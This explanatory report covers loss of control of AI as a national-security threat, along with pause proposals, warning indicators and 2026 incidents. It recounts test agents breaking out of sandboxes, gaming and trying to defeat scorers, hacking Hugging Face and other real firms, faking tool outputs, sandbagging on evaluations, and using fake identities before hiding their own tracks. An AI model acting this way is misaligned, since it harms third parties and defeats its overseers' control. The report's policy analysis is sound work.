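# Loss of control of AI as a national-security concern, and the case for and against a pause

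## What is meant by losing control of AI, and by pausing it?

Losing control of AI means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Some governments, AI companies and researchers now treat it as a threat to national security, but they disagree about how to respond. Some conclude that rival states should slow or halt the most advanced AI work together, and others that no state can safely slow down while a rival carries on. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because "loss of control" and "pause" can each mean several different things.

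### Four basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A program that only plays chess is not frontier AI, however well it plays. The frontier moves quickly. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. A rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to different systems each year unless it sets a fixed threshold.

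Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialized chips in data centers. Engineers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Collecting the coin and going to that location had required the same behavior during training, so good training results could not reveal the fault. The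 word "pursues" needs caution because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. In practice, most alignment research is about behavior.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic's own work is a partial example. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, but people still chose most of the problems and judged which results to trust. Anthropic does not think the full loop is inevitable, but it worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

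### How much control has to go?

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without specifying whether they can regain it. The wording of a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and would cover a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope.

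Whether an incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition used. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The incident was a loss of control under the senators' definition but not under the international report's, because people stopped it.

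Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter by grading it. They reviewed 130 works for Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, which they placed along two axes: severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three bands came out:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls short of the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to mark a national-level event.
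- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate. The middle band is probably the most useful to a security official, because it describes an emergency that a government could still do something about. Officials may also know the phrase "loss of control" in other senses. In defense, it can refer to an adversary taking over a nuclear weapon, and in nuclear regulation to a missing radioactive source.

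Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some consider the severe scenarios implausible, while others take extinction seriously as a possible outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" but still recommends continued monitoring, partly because better measurement guards against both overreaction and inaction.

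### Three routes to losing control

The most discussed route to losing control is a system acting against its operators. The international report lists three factors that would allow this. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as evading oversight or copying itself to new hardware, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and permissions to do harm. In one laboratory study that the report cites, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. This is evidence of capability, but weaker evidence of a tendency, because the instruction strongly encouraged such behavior. The third factor was absent because the oversight was only simulated.

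A person can also give control away by releasing a highly autonomous system without safeguards. The motive might be malice, a belief that AI should be free of human control, or emotional attachment to a chatbot. The system need not be misaligned, since it may do exactly what that person wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can act with a high degree of autonomy, including by earning cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. It also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, capabilities that only a few companies can build today will be available to many people, without effective safeguards, within about a year.

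The third route is gradual dependence, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until the people formally in charge can no longer intervene in practice. This can happen without any system rebelling or anyone releasing one recklessly. A government department that had used AI to run its benefits payments for ten years could still order a shutdown, but might then find that none of its staff knew how to do the work. Software development already has a mild version of this problem. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Engineers can still refuse a change, but this gives them less control as the share of the code they can read themselves shrinks.

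The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Stix and colleagues did not grade human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so their three bands are little help in measuring gradual loss of control.

A pause in training would affect the three routes to losing control unevenly. It would hold back the more capable systems that could overpower their operators, but it would not recall models that people have already downloaded. Dependence on existing models could also keep growing, and Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stayed at their mid-2026 level.

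### From a company's pause to a worldwide halt

In a pause, one or more developers or states temporarily stop developing AI beyond a stated level. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions have been met. Proposals for restraint differ widely on these points.

The easiest kind of pause to start is a unilateral one, in which one developer stops alone. OpenAI did this twice in three months in 2026, the second time in September after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Between the two announcements, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources toward safety. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so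 the company itself decides when its pause ends. Anthropic objects that unilateral pauses in general change which developer is ahead and accomplish little else.

A developer can instead commit in advance to stop if a test shows a dangerous capability, which policy writers call an if-then commitment. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for a scheme of this kind among developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. That wording leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to require a pause. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" risk tier at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that tier, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. If-then commitments also depend on the tests being reliable.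 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. They wanted coordination to last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. Testing that condition requires comparing the two rates of progress, and there is no agreed way to do so.

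A cap on training compute avoids that problem by limiting something countable. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would have to stop on the twelfth day. Half as many chips could run for twice as long, because the cap limits only the total. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it relatively visible. But a fixed cap allows more capable systems over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, and they can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute each time it runs.

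The strongest form of pause is an indefinite halt. The fullest version is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The institute distinguishes this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt if it chose to. Someone could support building the Off Switch and still think a halt today would be a mistake.

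### What opponents of a pause support

Many people who say they oppose a pause support some other form of restraint. The clearest example is the letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, asking for tools to pace AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option to slow down later. Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also distinguishes between building that option now and using it now. The signers made up about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by a count that Zvi reproduces, though senior people were heavily represented.

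The companies' own positions are mixed in the same way. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) becomes relative to people. Anthropic objects to stopping alone, warning that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Yet it was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It expects that it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

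President Donald Trump comes closer to rejecting the whole range. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but his administration had restricted the release of several frontier models that summer. Such restrictions limit who can use a model but don't stop its developer from training the next one.

### Timeline

- March 2023: an open letter asks for a six-month pause in AI development (ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*).
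- October 22, 2025: a public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*; wording in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).
- July 28, 2026: employees of frontier AI companies publish their letter on pacing (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)).
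- Late September 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI dangers (Condon).

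## Why would a state treat loss of control as a security threat?

The case for treating loss of control of AI as a security threat is that the damage could spread far and could endanger the state that built the system. National security institutions mostly plan against people, such as a rival government, a terrorist cell or a spy. An AI system that escapes its operators is different because it could harm a country without anyone intending harm.

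### Three threats, one of them without an enemy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats to national security from advanced AI: rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that nobody controls. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

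Rival states are a threat because no higher authority protects countries from each other, so each watches the others' relative power. Advanced AI might give one of them a "superweapon", such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once, or a way to locate hidden nuclear submarines. Rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states, are also a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and AI could give a similar group the expertise it lacks.

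In both cases AI strengthens an existing enemy, whereas loss of control is a threat even without one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated recursive self-improvement. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and a developer that runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Developers would have to rely on safeguards that are already unreliable for today's models, and they could not test the later stages at full scale without risking an actual loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control. This conclusion is a judgment rather than a measured result, and they concede that this threat is the least understood of the three.

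Loss of control involves no enemy, so a government cannot deter it by threatening to retaliate, as it can with an attacker. The developer responsible may already have tried hard to prevent the accident. Intelligence about a rival's intentions is also less useful, because a peaceful rival with careless engineers could be more dangerous than a hostile one with good engineers.

The second difference is that an accident in one state can harm the others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing to gain superiority endangers every other state's security. An escaped system might copy itself to data centers in several countries and steal money to pay for its expansion. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that events in one country could start a permanent, worldwide loss of control, so every country has a selfish interest in the others' safety.

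A state that stops its own AI project still faces the risk from other states' projects. Suppose two states each run a project with an independent 10% chance of an accident that would ruin both. Each state then faces a 19% risk (1 − 0.9²). If one of them stops, the risk falls to 10%. With five such projects, it would be 41%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. One state may decide that it needs an agreement that covers everyone. Another may decide that, since it can't escape the risk by stopping, it should at least make sure the most careful developer finishes first, and it will usually have its own developers in mind.

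The argument is strongest for the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that escalates a military conflict until two sides bomb each other. That would be a catastrophe for both sides, but the rest of the world might survive. Gradual dependence on AI affects other countries even less directly. If a government could no longer run its own ministries without AI, its neighbors might see an opportunity rather than a threat. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could spread this dependence, since armed forces that refused to automate would be no match for those that did, and each country would therefore follow the others.

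Finally, winning the race to build superintelligence would not protect a country that could not control what it built. The first country to build an atomic bomb could choose whether to use it, but this country would have no such choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the final victory might go to the AIs themselves. A winner that kept control could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently, which its rivals would also regard as a threat to their survival. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to fail or succeed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence by sabotage, builds on this reasoning.

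### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND presented a similar analysis to a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Two of the five problems concern rival states. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", or it might shift the balance of power more slowly toward the countries that adopt it best. A third problem, "empowered nonexperts", corresponds to the rogue actors in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

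Mitre places loss of control under "artificial entities", describing an AGI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs, which in the extreme case resists being turned off. A defense official may find this description easier to work with than that of an accident, because such an AGI resembles a new adversary. But the description leaves out gradual dependence on AI, in which no system resists human control.

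The remaining problem, instability, has no separate heading in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mitre argues that the pursuit of AGI could cause a conflict even if AGI never arrives. A government might act first if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that its rival was close to a decisive advantage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a later publication from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be the most dangerous one.

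Mitre gives no probabilities, but argues that the government should plan for AGI because it is plausible and its consequences would be profound. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) likewise focuses on plausibility, not certainty. Security officials normally plan this way, preparing for pandemics and terrorist attacks without knowing when or whether they will come. But plausibility is a low bar, since many terrible things are plausible. An agency that accepts the argument still needs to know which events would count, what it could do beforehand and how it would notice approaching danger.

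### From a scenario to a list of things to watch

Stix and colleagues address the first two questions. Their scale separates deviation from bounded loss of control using a threshold from a 2011 Homeland Security risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. Their 12 scenarios all lie far above this threshold, with damage from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight fall into the middle band and include pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. The other four end in human extinction. No scenario falls between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, although a first serious incident could easily be that size.

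The scale also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues meant to measure the two separately, but they had too little information about persistence. Their chart therefore cannot show an event that does modest damage but is very hard to stop, which is roughly what the early stages of gradual dependence would look like.

Stix and colleagues base their advice on what governments can do now on three things outside the AI model: its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the things in its environment that it could act through) and its permissions (what its operators authorize it to do with them). They set aside the question of which AI capabilities are dangerous because researchers have not agreed on the answer. For an AI agent that forecasts electricity demand for a grid operator, the deployment context is high-stakes because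 other services depend on the grid. A network link to the control software would be an affordance, and the right to send commands over that link would be a permission. The operator could study how a failure would spread, remove the link if forecasting doesn't require it, and otherwise let the agent read data but not send commands.

A government could adopt such rules for its own departments now, and require them of companies that run critical infrastructure, but keeping them in place would be harder. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems ever more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which some systems could cause a loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so they do not think that solving alignment would remove the danger. They recommend emergency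 plans, constant monitoring and limits on deployment for as long as that state lasts, which could be forever.

Noticing the danger in time is the subject of the Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 report. It applies a method called indications and warning, which US analysts developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop deployments. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The institute proposes seven indicators for loss of control:

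- Scheming: the system covertly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing aligned. Gaps in the record of its reasoning are one sign.
- Manipulation: it singles out vulnerable users or places where oversight is weak.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs in people, for example by giving different answers in tests and in real use.
- Self-preservation: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, perhaps by hiding its errors.
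- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it seeks access or tools beyond its limits, which may show up as unexpected network connections.
- Goal misgeneralization: it competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, like the coin-collecting agent that went to the old location.
- Model and behavior drift: its alignment gradually decays in use. A worrying future form would be a system that modifies itself, which unlogged changes to the model might reveal.

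The institute combines these into a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What observers would have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behavior |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different deployments, or two or more indicators together |
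| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

The scale is hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. The institute identifies deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. As an isolated incident it belongs at level 2, but its three indicators, along with the concealment and real harm, are marks of level 4. Perhaps for this reason, the institute declines to say which level the world is at. It also warns that companies may already have deployed a dangerous system widely by the time anyone declares level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond.

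The institute also doesn't assign the monitoring to any agency. It wrote for AI companies, researchers and policymakers in general, and promises to keep monitoring the risk itself. This matters because an intelligence agency would have less direct access to the evidence than it had in the Cold War, when governments watched missiles and troops with their own satellites and listening posts. The best records of an AI model's network connections, permission requests and training changes belong to the company that runs it, so an agency would need the company's cooperation or a legal right to see them.

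In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed getting that information through regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline with trained specialists, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, an emergency unit and regular drills. They illustrate the need with a loss-of-control scenario in which a company's new model speeds up the company's research tenfold, and competitive pressure leads the company to let the model do much of the research. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. Some national security officials have heard of the danger but rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons.

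### Loss of control in law

Laws that address loss of control mainly place duties on developers. California's Senate Bill 53, as Stix and colleagues describe it, counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk that covered companies must assess and mitigate. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

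Read literally, the phrase "reliably direct" in the EU definition could cover trivial events, such as when one of OpenAI's agents bought something without asking after the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues think the code does not extend that far, because its drafters reserved the term "systemic risk" for things that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale.

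These rules could give officials some of the information a warning system needs. But they would do little about an accident at a foreign developer that stays out of the California and EU markets, and that kind of accident is what makes loss of control an issue between countries.

### What US security practitioners believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the AI Risk Barometer, a survey that asked people about their own forecasts and about policy. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026. All the respondents were in the United States, and 87% had worked for its government, with a median of ten years' service.

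The 111 respondents are not a representative sample of the US security establishment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and suggestions from other respondents, which may have favored people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the work.

Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Far fewer expected mass death, with 26% putting the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Many respondents therefore seem to expect a loss of control that people survive and perhaps reverse, which is closer to the middle of Stix and colleagues' scale than to the top.

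According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is 31% of the full sample.

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. In written comments, some pointed out that the government has no framework for turning a warning into a decision. None of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and 48% said it would depend entirely on the system's implementation.

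The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the incidents of that summer would surely have influenced the results.

### Does calling it a security threat help?

Treating loss of control as a security threat has practical advantages, because security agencies have money, cleared staff and experience with emergencies, and they can get a president's attention quickly. Several survey respondents complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to trust companies' claims. Resident inspectors and a specialist emergency unit would help with that, and a government is more likely to pay for them if it sees the danger as a national threat rather than a product defect.

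Emergency powers are a more mixed benefit, because a government can use them to speed up AI development as well as to restrain it. A US congressional commission has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea. They expect that in such a project the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry, to channel AI chips to its own researchers.

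The main objection to calling AI a security matter is that it intensifies the race to build it. Security institutions exist largely to compare their country with its rivals. If they hear that AI will decide national survival, many will conclude that their country must have it first. The rival then sees a buildup and cannot tell whether it is defensive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive each other rather than from a real clash of interests. Mitre's worry about instability is similar.

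There is some evidence for the objection. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In the survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce it. When respondents chose their top three threats, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Loss of control may therefore get little attention even if it is on the security agenda. None of this proves that the security label causes the race. The escalation question was about AI itself, and the Pentagon would want advanced AI whatever anyone called it.

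Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance, and that trying to keep them out of the matter cannot change this. If so, leaving loss of control off the list of security threats would not stop the race, and officials would hear about rivals and terrorists but not about the danger they share with their rivals. The survey gives this reply some support, since its respondents were not eager to race. On the balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned toward safety, 29% leaned toward speed and 38% chose a balanced approach. Only 10% wanted to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, and 61% favored arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. They were less hopeful about diplomacy in practice, and ranked international coordination last among the ways to reduce catastrophic risk.

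The reply is weaker on secrecy. A warning about a shared danger does the most good if it reaches every state that could cause the accident. But a detailed account of how a frontier model got around its controls also reveals what the model can do, so an agency will be inclined to classify it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail partly because each side would fear the other's secret work, so an agency that hides its evidence makes restraint harder to agree on. Wasil and colleagues want the United States to protect model weights from theft and also to build channels for telling other countries about AI emergencies quickly. These aims are compatible only if officials decide before an emergency what they would be willing to tell a rival.

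## What do the incidents and measurements of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. Some readers see these cases as early losses of control, and others see them as carelessness by the people who ran the tests. New measurements that year of how fast AI is improving also help estimate how long any safeguard is likely to remain adequate.

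### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access. The company ran the test without the safeguards on its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages, so that agents could install programs.

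Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and the test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of them the permitted flaw does not lead to the flag. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents in the package store. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

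Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags and received perfect scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them, so they spent the following days trying to defeat that check.

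Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find information about the scorer there. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined in, and a few of them assigned work to the others. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

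Besides Hugging Face, the agents broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and into a user's account at another service. Between July 13 and 19, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

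OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. A large share of the agents had stopped running early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found that their own agents were responsible, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

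OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the package store in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. The new message board appeared on July 8.

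### What remains uncertain about the breach

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says that a primary motive was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of the 100 agents they examined that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Most had both motives, so this is largely a difference of emphasis, but it still matters because an agent that plans to deceive its evaluator is more worrying than one that copies an answer.

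Agents faked tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer, and only rarely about hiding from people.

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. A few declined to take part. One vetoed another's proposal to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering, but the hacking continued. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

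These findings about reasoning are less certain than the account of the damage, for which Hugging Face has published evidence from its own systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. There was too much material for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

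The investigators' remit did not cover causes in training, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that some were rewarded for it. In one case, an agent whose task was to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and scored highly. Unauthorized communication between agents also rose during the run. OpenAI says only that this training may have contributed to the breach, which would mean the company had unknowingly taught its models to behave this way.

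### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company found a fourth in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so Claude could reach the internet without having to break out of it.

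- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
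- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic judged that the first three incidents it found were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted the model from various points in the transcript. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, clearer signs that the target was real should have made the model stop. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it had been reckless.

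The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth gave different results. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model stopped, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the experiment cannot show what they would do to a real target.

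### The British test

AISI is a government body that sells no models, so it is a useful check on the companies. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

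In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm.

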